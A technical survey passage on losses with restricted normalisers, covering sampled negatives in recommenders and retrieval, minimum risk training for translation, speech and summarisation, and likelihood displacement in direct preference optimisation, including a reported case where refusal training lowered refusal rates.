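The correction raised the hit rate on both datasets, and by half on Steam. In-batch negatives still did worse than uniform ones on Steam, even though they should be harder and therefore more informative. On MovieLens, the corrected losses beat the full softmax they are meant to approximate, so a closer approximation does not guarantee better recommendations.

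The standard derivation treats the right item as if it, like the negatives, were drawn from q, when in fact it is always present. To correct for this, Khrylchenko and colleagues remove the right item from the sum in the denominator and multiply the loss by the model's estimated probability of choosing a wrong item. This brings the average gradient closer to that of the full softmax when there are few negatives. They call the flaw a bias, but the standard correction is still consistent, because its loss is the ranking form of NCE, which Ma and Collins showed to have the right optimum with any number of independent draws from q.

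The benefit was larger on a music streaming service with over 300 billion recorded interactions. The model had to find the tracks that users would play the next day, and each training step used 8,192 uniform and 8,192 in-batch negatives. With 1,000 suggestions per user, it found 31.3% of those tracks without the correction, 43.1% with the standard version and 46.2% with the improved one. With only ten suggestions, the figures were 6.8%, 7.6% and 7.0%, so the improved version did worse than the standard one and only slightly better than no correction. Khrylchenko and colleagues leave the reason open.

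### No negatives, easy negatives and false negatives

Without negatives, giving every word the same very long vector would bring word2vec's loss close to zero. LeCun and colleagues' square-function networks collapsed in a similar way.

Easy negatives prevent the collapse, but they soon produce very small updates. Khrylchenko and colleagues show that the gradient of the ranking form contains the factor 1 − v, where v is the right word's share of the restricted normaliser. Suppose the right word has a probability of 0.10, ten plausible competitors have 0.08 each, and the remaining words of a 10,000-word vocabulary share the last 0.10. Twenty uniform draws will miss all ten competitors about 98% of the time. When they do, v is about 0.998 and the update has only 0.2% of its full strength, although the model gives the right word a probability of just 0.10. When the draws include one competitor,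 the strength rises to about 44%. The optimum is still correct, but nearly all training steps barely change the model.

*Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same difficulty in models that predict the next state of an environment. The usual remedies are more negatives or a better noise distribution. The paper instead adds random noise of various strengths to the data, which makes real and false states harder to tell apart.

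In search, developers often deliberately look for hard negatives. They run an existing search engine on each training question and take passages that rank high but that nobody has marked as relevant. Many of these turn out to be right answers. In MS MARCO, a widely used set of search questions, human assessors looked at only a few passages per question, so other relevant passages remained unmarked. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, had GPT-4o-mini flag suspicious negatives and the stronger GPT-4o check them. They counted at least one false negative for 326,301 of 485,823 MS MARCO questions (67%), although their text gives a maximum of 56%. In a dataset of scientific papers, the share was about 3%.

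They then retrained two search models on seven datasets and tested them on 16 search tasks. The scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, reward relevant passages near the top of the first ten results:

| Treatment of false negatives | E5 (110 million parameters) | Qwen2.5-7B (7.6 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 0.508 | 0.504 |
| Drop the whole training example | 0.506 | not tested |
| Drop only the false negatives | 0.511 | 0.502 |
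| Relabel them as right answers | 0.515 | 0.518 |

Relabelling the false negatives helped both models. Removing them instead raised the smaller model's score by 0.003 and lowered the larger model's by 0.002. Most of the benefit of relabelling therefore seems to have come from the additional right answers, so the table is only weak evidence that treating right answers as negatives had done much damage.

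NCE still works when a negative happens to be right. A random draw from q can produce the real word, and the ratio p/q accounts for how often this happens. Hard negatives from a search engine have no known q, so there is no log q to subtract, and training lowers the scores of all plausible passages that lack a label. *ARHN* (2026) describes the resulting gradients as conflicting, since the same kind of passage is a right answer in one example and a wrong one in another. Some developers therefore filter out the hardest negatives, much as the best repairs to PRO excluded extreme pairs.

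Simple in-batch sampling can also produce false negatives when answers repeat. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) reports that the name of a drug or an organ can be the answer to thousands of exam questions, so an answer taken from another question in the batch is often correct for the current question too. The developers exclude repeated answers from the negatives rather than diluting them with a larger batch.

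## Neural sequence models: losses over sampled candidate sentences

Neural translation models that build words from smaller pieces can train token by token with the full normaliser. From about 2015, researchers nevertheless added a second training stage that compares whole sentences and again uses a restricted normaliser. The most common sentence-level losses also lack noise-contrastive estimation's correction for sampling.

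### Why train on whole sentences

In token-level training, a model learns to predict each word of a human translation from the words before it. Ranzato and colleagues raised two objections to this in 2015, and Shen, Cheng and colleagues took up both in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2015). The first, known as exposure bias, is that the preceding words always come from the human translation during training but come from the model in use, so the model is not trained to continue after its own mistakes. The second is that the loss is computed one word at a time, while BLEU and similar metrics score whole sentences or documents.

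Cross-entropy also treats the human text as the only right answer. In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out that a model with zero loss would give every other summary a probability of zero, and that the loss does not depend on which of two imperfect summaries the model ranks higher. They had BART, a pretrained summariser, write several summaries of each news article, and picked the best and the worst by ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human summary. BART gave the better one the higher probability in 54.8% of cases, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

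### Minimum risk training

Shen and colleagues wanted to minimise the expected error of the model's translations. If Δ(y) is the error of a translation y, this risk is the sum of P(y)·Δ(y) over every possible translation, which nobody can compute. Their method replaces it with a sum over a small set S:

1. Sample up to 100 translations of the sentence from the current model, remove duplicates, and add the human translation.
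2. Raise each candidate's probability to the power α and divide by the total over the set, which gives Q(y) = P(y)^α / (sum over y′ in S of P(y′)^α).
3. Adjust the model to lower the sum of Q(y)·Δ(y), where Δ(y) is usually the negative of a sentence-level BLEU score.

The error measure can be any function that assigns a number to a sentence, since the gradient passes only through the probabilities. Training starts from a model already trained with cross-entropy.

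Shen and colleagues found that the best α was 0.005. Translation quality dropped sharply at 0.1 and was also lower at 0.0001. A sentence's probability is the product of many word probabilities, so two candidates can easily differ by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. With α = 1, the likelier candidate would have practically all the weight. With α = 0.1 it has 7.4 times the weight of the other, and with α = 0.005 only 1.1 times. A small α therefore keeps many candidates in the comparison, as acoustic scaling does for the paths in a lattice.

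On Chinese–English, minimum risk training raised BLEU by up to 7.2 points over cross-entropy. Two people compared 100 pairs of translations without knowing which system produced each one. They preferred the minimum risk translation in about 54% of cases and the cross-entropy translation in about 23%. The BLEU gains were much smaller on English–French (29.9 to 31.3) and English–German (16.5 to 18.0). Shen and colleagues suggest that the Chinese–English data gave a better measure of error because it had four human translations per sentence, and that more distant languages benefit more.

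### A constant that cancels

Suppose training multiplies the probability of every candidate in the set by the same constant c. Then

Q(y) = (c·P(y))^α / (sum of (c·P(y′))^α) = c^α·P(y)^α / (c^α·sum of P(y′)^α)

and c^α cancels, so Q and the loss stay as they were. Take three candidates with errors of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and let α be 1:

| | Probabilities of the candidates | Shares Q | Loss | Probability of all other translations |
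|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.3 | 60% |
| After | 0.002, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.3 | 99.6% |

This is the same freedom that the pair loss has, but for a set of any size. Drawing a new set from the current model at each step limits the damage, because in the second row a fresh draw has only a 0.4% chance of being one of the three candidates. But this protection is incomplete if training adds a particular sentence to every set regardless of its probability.

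*Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017) reports that adding the human translation to the candidate set could make training unstable. The model learned to score the human translation slightly higher than the other candidates while giving low probabilities to nearly everything, which ruined the translations it generated. Since the probabilities of all translations must add up to 1, the model had spread them thinly over an enormous number of sentences.

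Their losses use the average log-probability per token, so that long and short candidates are comparable, and the constant then applies to every token. If the probability of each token in a 20-token sentence halves, the sentence becomes about a million times less probable, but the loss stays the same if the other candidates' token probabilities also halve. Edunov and colleagues solved the problem by leaving out the human translation and using the candidate with the best BLEU score wherever a loss needed a right answer. Shen and colleagues had included the human translation without reporting a collapse, perhaps because it was only one of up to a hundred candidates with nearly equal weights.

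Renormalising also changes what training aims at. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, prove this with a model that has one parameter θ and three outputs:

| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | θ | 1 |
| b | 2θ² | 0 |
| c | 1 − θ − 2θ² | 0.5 |

The expected reward is highest at θ = 0.25, but training on renormalised samples of two outputs settles at about 0.295. Raising θ makes b more likely as well as a, and comparing outputs only within a pair weighs these effects incorrectly. In this example the error barely lowers the expected reward, from 0.5625 at the optimum to 0.5605 where training ends. Even so, minimum risk training is not guaranteed to minimise risk.

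### Combining the sentence loss with the token loss

Edunov and colleagues compared five sentence-level losses on German–English translation of transcribed talks. Some maximised the best candidate's share of the candidate set's probability, some enforced a margin between candidates, and one was the expected risk. They combined each with a token-level loss, cross-entropy with label smoothing, which reserves a small part of the target probability for words other than the correct one. The combined losses scored between 32.55 and 32.84 BLEU, compared with 32.23 for the token-level loss alone.

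What they added to the sentence loss mattered more than its exact form. In a separate test with five candidates per sentence, they varied the combination:

| Training loss | Test BLEU |
|---|---|
| Token loss only | 32.21 |
| Expected risk only | 32.45 |
| Token loss or risk, chosen at random for each sentence | 32.61 |
| Risk, but token loss where the model has become worse at predicting the human translation | 32.79 |
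| Weighted sum, with 0.3 on the token loss and 0.7 on the risk | 32.85 |

Training on risk alone gained 0.24 points over token training, and training on a weighted sum of the two losses gained 0.64. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.1 in similar experiments, so the token term made a real difference. The model did not degenerate without it, perhaps because each step drew new candidates from the current model.

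Edunov and colleagues also tried generating the candidates only once, before training. This lowered the score with the weighted sum to 32.44, about as large a drop as from removing the token term. They suggest that the model may learn to tell a fixed set of candidates apart after a single update and then learn little more from it. However, fixed candidates made training 26 times faster, which is a strong argument for accepting a slightly worse model.

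On headline writing, dropping the token term lowered the validation score for single-word overlap only from 36.67 to 36.59, but lowered the score for word-pair overlap from 18.05 to 17.34. Even with the token term, a sentence loss based on single-word overlap raised the test score for single words from 36.53 to 36.96 and lowered the one for word pairs from 18.10 to 17.61. The token term therefore does not prevent a model from improving on the measure it trains on at the expense of another. More candidates would not correct this, because the fault lies in the measure.

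### Word errors over a list of four

In *Minimum Word Error Rate Training for Attention-based Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Prabhavalkar, Sainath and colleagues (2017) applied the same idea to speech recognisers that write out a transcript letter by letter. They used about 15 million utterances from Google voice search. Their loss is the average number of word errors over an N-best list, weighted by each transcript's share of the list's total probability. The list comes from beam search, the usual way of generating output, which extends only the most probable partial transcripts at each step. Lists of four transcripts worked about as well as longer ones.

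They added cross-entropy to the word-error loss, weighting it 0.01 against 1, and likened this to the frame smoothing used in older recognisers. They found the added term important for stable training, and *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2017) also recommends it.

How much a cross-entropy weight of 0.01 matters depends on how strongly the loss over the list still pushes on the transcripts. As in minimum phone error training, the push on a transcript is its share of the list times the difference between its errors and the weighted average. If the right transcript has a share of 0.25 and one error fewer than the average, the push is 0.25, which is 25 times that of the cross-entropy term. As the right transcript's share approaches 1, this push falls towards zero, while the push from the cross-entropy term stays at 0.01.

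These are the word error rates on the test set, before and after a large language model of the older, word-counting kind reordered the transcripts:

| Recogniser | Direct output | After reordering |
|---|---|---|
| One-directional network, cross-entropy | 8.1% | 7.3% |
| The same with word-error training | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Bidirectional network, cross-entropy | 7.2% | 6.6% |
| The same with word-error training | 6.9% | 6.2% |
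| Conventional recogniser with lattice-based training | 7.5% | 6.7% |

Prabhavalkar and colleagues also tested a version without renormalisation, which draws transcripts at random from the model and averages their errors. This estimates the true expected error without the bias that Choshen and colleagues describe. On held-out recordings it halved the expected number of errors, as intended, but the transcripts found by beam search got worse. Prabhavalkar and colleagues think this is probably because random sampling also draws improbable transcripts, while beam search keeps only the most probable ones. Here the restricted list did better because it contained the outputs the finished recogniser would choose between.

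### Summaries ranked by quality

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest case of a model that can rank summaries but can no longer generate them. They had a trained summariser generate candidates, sorted these by ROUGE, and required each candidate's length-adjusted log-probability to exceed that of every worse candidate by a margin that grows with the difference in rank. This hinge loss depends only on the differences between these log-probabilities, so all the candidates can still become less probable together.

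They varied the weight on this ranking loss, with cross-entropy always at a weight of 1. The scores count overlapping single words on CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles:

| Weight on the ranking loss | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy only) | 44.29 |
| 0.1 | 45.08 |
| 1 | 46.01 |
| 10 | 47.22 |
| 100 | 47.78 |
| 1,000 | 46.83 |
| Ranking loss only | could no longer generate; 47.28 when choosing among another model's summaries |

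The model in the last row had learned to compare summaries well. When it chose among summaries written by the original BART, its picks scored three points higher than BART's own. But it could not write summaries itself, because writing requires a sensible probability for each next word, which the ranking loss does not enforce. At the best setting, cross-entropy made up only about 1% of the combined weight. Liu and colleagues describe it as a normaliser that keeps the probability balanced across the whole sequence.

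The ranking loss in turn corrected an error that cross-entropy could not. Some of the human summaries in the dataset contain the words "click here", left over from a web link. BART learned the phrase and produced it in 96 test summaries, while the model trained with the combined loss never did. Summaries with the phrase rarely scored well, so the ranking loss probably made them less likely.

Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, obtained a less dramatic result from a similar method. They generated candidates once from a trained model and ranked them by how closely their internal representations matched those of the human text, so as not to train on the measure they would report. The loss they recommend compares two candidates at a time:

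max(0, β − log P(better) + log P(worse))

This is a hinge loss with a margin of β. The regulariser was either cross-entropy on the human text or a penalty on changes in the model's next-word probabilities, relative to the model before this stage. On average over four summarisation datasets, ROUGE improved by 4.06% with cross-entropy, 4.09% with the penalty and 3.48% with neither, so about 85% of the gain remained without a regulariser.

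It is unclear why one model could no longer generate text while the other got only slightly worse. Both methods use a bounded loss and take their candidates from a trained model. Both groups also removed cross-entropy entirely, which left more of their models' behaviour to be trained only on differences between candidates. The ranking loss of Liu and colleagues demands a wider gap between candidates further apart in the list, so it may require larger changes to the probabilities than a pair loss with one fixed margin. Neither paper compares the two losses without a regulariser.

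The ranking seems to extend to summaries that were not compared during training. Ordinary summarisers get worse when beam search considers more candidates, because the wider search finds poor summaries that have a high probability under the model. When Liu and colleagues widened the search from 4 to 100 candidates, BART's score fell from 44.29 to 42.79, while the combined model's rose from 47.78 to 48.23. Zhao and colleagues saw the same reversal, and their gains persisted in models ranging from 50 million to 2 billion parameters.

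### Does the measure of quality matter?

Choshen and colleagues doubted that training of this kind teaches a translation model much. They mainly criticized REINFORCE, the basic reinforcement learning method for such models, which samples an output and raises its log-probability in proportion to its reward. When they trained a German–English model this way with BLEU as the reward, its test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every output a reward of 1, so that the reward contained no information about quality, the score still rose to 30.72.

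They attribute the gain to sharpening, which makes already likely words more likely. Sharpening can happen without any useful reward. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. With a constant reward and a step size of 1, sampling the likely word widens the gap between their scores by 0.2, and sampling the unlikely word narrows it by 1.8. The average change is zero, but nine steps out of ten make the distribution sharper. A translation model is rarely trained on the same context more than a few times, so in most contexts all of its steps may be sharpening ones. In the German–English experiment, the average entropy of the next-word distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, fell from 3.45 to 2.82.

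Simulations suggested that the method would also be too slow to correct most mistakes. Choshen and colleagues took real next-word distributions over 30,715 tokens and gave the highest reward to one target token. After 100,000 steps, the target became the most probable token only if it had started in second place. In their translation model, the right token ranked fourth or lower in about half the cases.

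This evidence bears less directly on minimum risk training. A constant reward cannot sharpen the model's distribution under a renormalised loss. The shares Q always add up to 1, so the loss is constant and its gradient is exactly zero at every step, not just on average. When Choshen and colleagues simulated minimum risk training with an informative reward, they saw only slight sharpening, though the target token again had to start among the most probable tokens to become the most probable.

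Results from the other papers also suggest that sharpening is not the whole explanation. Shen and colleagues trained on three measures of error and got validation BLEU scores of 36.7, 32.3 and 30.1, compared with 30.5 for cross-entropy. These scores would probably be closer if the measure did not matter, although the measures also differ in scale, which changes the size of the training steps. In Liu and colleagues' summarisation experiments on CNN/DailyMail, the model improved while becoming less sharp. Its average confidence in its words fell from 0.74 to 0.67, while its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.43. The model was trained with a loss that ranks candidates, not with REINFORCE, so this result does not refute the German–English experiment.

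Choshen and colleagues cautiously suggested that improvements may come partly from effects unrelated to the reward. Kiegeland and Kreutzer contested this claim in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021). Minimum risk training may also have a benefit that BLEU would hardly measure. Wang and Sennrich reported in 2020 that it reduced hallucinations, which are fluent translations that have little to do with the source sentence.

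The practical gains shrank as the starting models improved. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, notes that reinforcement learning had difficulty improving on strong recent systems, and that BLEU gains in one large 2016 project did not show up in human evaluation. However, in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Wu, Tian and colleagues called such training unstable but reported the best Chinese–English results of the time on a standard test, after working out how to combine it with additional monolingual text.

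In speech recognition, *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) finds that word-error training helps newer recognisers less than it helped older ones. This may be because the older networks had learned only to classify separate frames, while the newer ones have already trained on whole sequences. The method is still used as a final stage after ordinary training, as *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025) describes it. In translation, *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) uses minimum risk training for a different purpose, to study the automatic measures themselves, because a model trained hard on a faulty measure can expose its faults.

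## Direct preference optimisation: why the preferred answer can become less likely

The sentence-level losses for translation and summarisation rank several candidates by an automatic measure. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, uses only two responses to each prompt, one chosen and one rejected by people or a strong language model. Training should make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, but often both become less likely. Several groups reported this effect, called likelihood displacement, in 2024. *ACPO*, a 2026 paper, tries to counteract it in models that process images as well as text, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls it a critical issue.

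### From a reward to a pair loss

DPO is a shortcut for an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has two stages. The first trains a reward model, which gives each response y a number r(y), on the same kind of comparisons. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which *ACPO* (2026) writes as

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

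where σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)), as in word2vec's loss. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and a response with a lead of 2.2 wins 90% of the time.

The second stage trains the language model π to earn high rewards without moving far from the reference model π_ref, usually a copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning (cross-entropy training on good responses). It maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

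The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses that π produces. It is zero if the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and β sets how much a given divergence costs. The best possible model has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = the sum of π_ref(y′) · exp(r(y′)/β) over every response y′

π* maximises the objective because it can be written as β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π and π* are the same.

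DPO uses this formula in reverse. If π is the best model for some reward, that reward must be r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. When this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry model, the two copies of β log Z cancel. The negative log-probability of the observed preference is then

loss = log(1 + exp(−β·m)), with m = log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))

This is the pair loss with each response scored by its log-ratio, the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed since training began. The margin m starts at zero, so every pair starts with a loss of 0.693.

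The cancellation makes DPO practical, because nobody can compute Z, but it also removes every other response from the loss. In the original objective, the KL penalty averages over everything the model might write. In DPO, the reference model enters the loss for a prompt only through its probabilities for the two responses in the pair. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, illustrate the consequence with a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. From there, two very different models have the same loss:

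| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses | Margin m | Loss with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 2.3 | 0.585 |
| Both fall | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.959 | 2.3 | 0.585 |

Cho and colleagues also point out that driving the rejected response's probability towards zero is enough to minimise the loss, whatever happens to the chosen response. In this example, the chosen response can only become 2.5 times as probable, which adds at most 0.92 to the margin, whereas lowering the rejected response's probability can add any amount. This limit matters less for real responses, which typically have a log-probability of around −130 and so have plenty of room to rise.

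### What β restrains, and when it stops

The smaller β is, the further a given preference can move the model. If a share p of judges prefers the chosen response, the average loss is lowest when β·m equals log(p/(1 − p)). This gives the following best margins:

| Judges who prefer the chosen response | Best margin, β = 1 | Best margin, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 22 |
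| 99% | 4.6 | 46 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

With the common setting of β = 0.1, a 90% preference multiplies the odds between the two responses by about 3.5 billion. This is a change of about 22 in log-odds, which is only 0.11 per token when spread over 200 tokens.

The last row shows the case Azar and colleagues raised in 2023. When a preference is certain, the Bradley–Terry model can match it only with an infinite difference in rewards. The best-fitting model then gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β and however likely that response was under the reference model. Preference datasets usually have one judgement per pair, so the loss treats almost every preference as certain, even if a hundred judges would have split 60 to 40. Cho and colleagues list this problem, which they call reward divergence, among DPO's known limitations.

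In a training run of ordinary length, β still matters because it controls how quickly the updates weaken as the margin m grows. Each update has a strength of β·σ(−β·m). With β = 0.1, the strength is 0.05 at the start and still 0.01 when the margin reaches 22. With β = 1, it starts at 0.5 but is almost zero by then. A larger β therefore slows the model down sooner, but no value of β makes training stop when the preference is certain.

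The margin could grow to infinity with the chosen response at a probability of 1, so an infinite margin does not by itself make that response less likely. Training can still lower the response's probability because of how the model computes its probabilities.

### A displacement worked by hand

Suppose a model has three possible answers, each one token long. A is chosen, B is rejected, and C is unseen. An answer's score is the dot product of its output vector with the hidden state, which is the model's vector summary of the prompt. The hidden state is (−0.144, 0).

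| | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output vector | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Score | −0.288 | −0.288 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Change in score after a small step s | +s | 0 | +3s |
| Change in log-probability | −0.5s | −1.5s | +1.5s |

The margin between A and B grows fastest when the hidden state moves in the direction of A's vector minus B's, which is (0, 1). A step of size s in this direction raises A's score by s, leaves B's unchanged and raises C's by 3s. The average change, weighted by the probabilities, is 0.3s + 0.4 × 3s = 1.5s. The logarithm of the normaliser rises by this amount, so A's log-probability falls by 0.5s, B's falls by 1.5s and C's rises by 1.5s. The margin grows by s, as intended, but A becomes less likely and C more likely.

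More steps in the same direction make this worse. When the hidden state has moved one unit, to (−0.144, 1), A's probability is down to 0.09, even though the loss with β = 1 has fallen from 0.693 to 0.313. B's probability is 0.03 and C's is 0.88.

This happens because A and B have similar vectors. Subtracting one from the other removes the (2, 0) they share, which makes up most of A, and leaves a direction in which C extends three times as far as A. Training the output vectors in the same step would only reduce the fall in A's log-probability from 0.5s to 0.48s.

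### Yes instead of No

Razin and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally for one-token answers. An unseen token gains more relative to the others when its output vector aligns more closely with the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors. The chosen token tends to become less likely when its vector is similar to the rejected one, and when the vectors of other probable tokens align with the difference. In the example, the part of the difference perpendicular to A is twice as long as the part along A. Razin and colleagues often find a large perpendicular part in real models. Since output vectors partly encode meaning, a token can gain even if its meaning is unrelated or opposite to the chosen token's.

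Razin and colleagues define displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses over a dataset while the training loss also falls. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes displacement more extremely, as DPO's tendency to take the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses to zero. The experiments of Razin and colleagues show that displacement does not always go that far.

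Each prompt in these experiments contains a statement, and the model says in one token whether it agrees. After one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, with one chosen and one rejected token. The table gives the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
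|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | another form of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

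Other forms of the chosen token differ from it only in a capital letter or a leading space. When the two tokens were "Yes" and "No", most of the gain in probability went to these forms, and the model still agreed with the statement. When the two tokens meant nearly the same thing, some of the gain went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

Displacement can occur without limited model capacity, interference between many training examples or tokens, or prior supervised fine-tuning, all of which earlier papers had blamed. The experiments had one prompt and one token per answer, and the results were similar without the fine-tuning stage. They were also similar with IPO, another preference loss, so the logistic form of DPO's loss is not essential either.

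### A score for similar responses

For longer responses, the hidden states matter as well as the output vectors. The model has a separate hidden state for each position in a response. Let H⁺ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and H⁻ the sum over the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score of Razin and colleagues is

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

If H⁺ is (3, 1), a rejected response with a sum of (4, 1) scores 13 − 10 = 3, and one with a sum of (1, 3) scores 6 − 10 = −4. The higher the score, the more the chosen response's probability should fall. The score simplifies the exact result, in which each product of two hidden states has its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that most coefficients were positive and set them all to 1. Their proof also assumes, like the worked example, that training can change hidden states directly,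 whereas in a real model training changes them through the other parameters.

They tested the score by ranking the pairs in two preference datasets and training models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, the higher a group's scores, the more the likelihood of its chosen responses fell, without exception. In the lowest-scoring groups, that likelihood rose. Two simpler measures, the number of edits that turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final hidden states, did not predict the fall.

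The score also rises with the length of the rejected response, because the hidden states of different responses nearly always point in roughly similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of their inner products were positive. A long rejected response therefore adds many positive terms to the score, even if its content is unlike that of the chosen response.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, reach a condition of the same shape from the gradients. Let g⁺ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, which is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise it fastest, and let g⁻ be the same for the rejected response. After one small DPO step, the probabilities change in proportion to

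chosen: π(chosen) × (g⁺ · g⁺ − g⁺ · g⁻)

rejected: π(rejected) × (g⁺ · g⁻ − g⁻ · g⁻)

The chosen response becomes less likely exactly when g⁺ · g⁻ is larger than g⁺ · g⁺. In the worked example, these products are 1.39 and 0.89, and subtracting the first from the second gives the −0.5 in the table. Jian and colleagues tracked both expressions while training a small Qwen model. The chosen response slowly became more likely while its expression was positive, then less likely once the expression turned negative. The rejected response became less likely throughout.

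Pairs with similar responses are common. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note that UltraFeedback contains answers from different language models to the same prompt, with GPT-4 as the judge. In one of its pairs, both the chosen and the rejected response are the single word "Female." They found that g⁺ · g⁻ was positive for 71.4% of the test pairs with a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. A chosen response becomes less likely only if this product also exceeds g⁺ · g⁺, so the share that would fall could be smaller. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell on test data too, so displacement is not just overfitting to the training pairs.

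### Training to refuse that undid refusals

The most worrying result of Razin and colleagues concerns safety. They took two models that already refused many harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more by training them with DPO. The model being trained wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt, and a separate model labelled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal was preferred to a non-refusal, and if both responses were of the same kind, a reward model picked the preferred one.

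After training, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. This training didn't involve the compromise with helpfulness that is common in safety training, because every prompt was unsafe and refusing was the only goal.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so the loss lowered the probability of one refusal to raise that of another. This resembles training on "No" over "Never". The probability of the chosen refusals fell, and the models began to comply with requests that they had refused twice before. Pairs of two refusals tended to have higher similarity scores than pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two harmful answers, lowered the refusal rate. Removing the pairs with the highest similarity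 scores prevented the fall in refusals.

The labels in this experiment were correct, and the model itself generated the responses just before training. This was not enough to prevent the problem, because comparing two refusals gives no information about harmful answers.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute displacement to the downward push on the rejected response. They trained Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of response, including rephrased versions of the chosen and rejected ones. All of these fell during DPO. Rephrased versions of the chosen response fell faster than the chosen response itself, and rephrased versions of the rejected response fell faster still. Since probabilities sum to 1, some other responses must have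 become more likely.

The earlier example of an unbalanced loss, with freely adjustable scores, shows where the probability can go. A step that only lowers B raises every other score in proportion to that output's current probability, so the most likely output gains the most. The effect on the rest depends on how likely B was:

| | A | B (pushed down) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, B unlikely | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
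| Change in log-probability for a step s | −0.32s | −1.32s | +0.28s | −0.32s |
| Probabilities, B likely | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Change in log-probability for a step s | +0.24s | −0.36s | +0.44s | +0.24s |

When B is likely, lowering its probability frees a lot of probability for the other outputs, and they all gain. When B is unlikely, little is freed, and C gains at the expense of A and D as well. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is stronger the less likely the rejected output is and the more the model concentrates its probability on a few outputs. Pretrained models usually concentrate their probability this way, and off-policy responses are often unlikely under the model being trained.

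To look for the effect in a real model, Ren and Sutherland took the most likely token at each position of the chosen response, given the words before it, and added up their log-probabilities. Over eight passes of DPO, the sum rose from −113 to −63. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the chosen response by less, from −130 to −90. Probability had moved to the tokens the model already favoured at each position, which may not form a good or even coherent response. Ren and Sutherland suggest this could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

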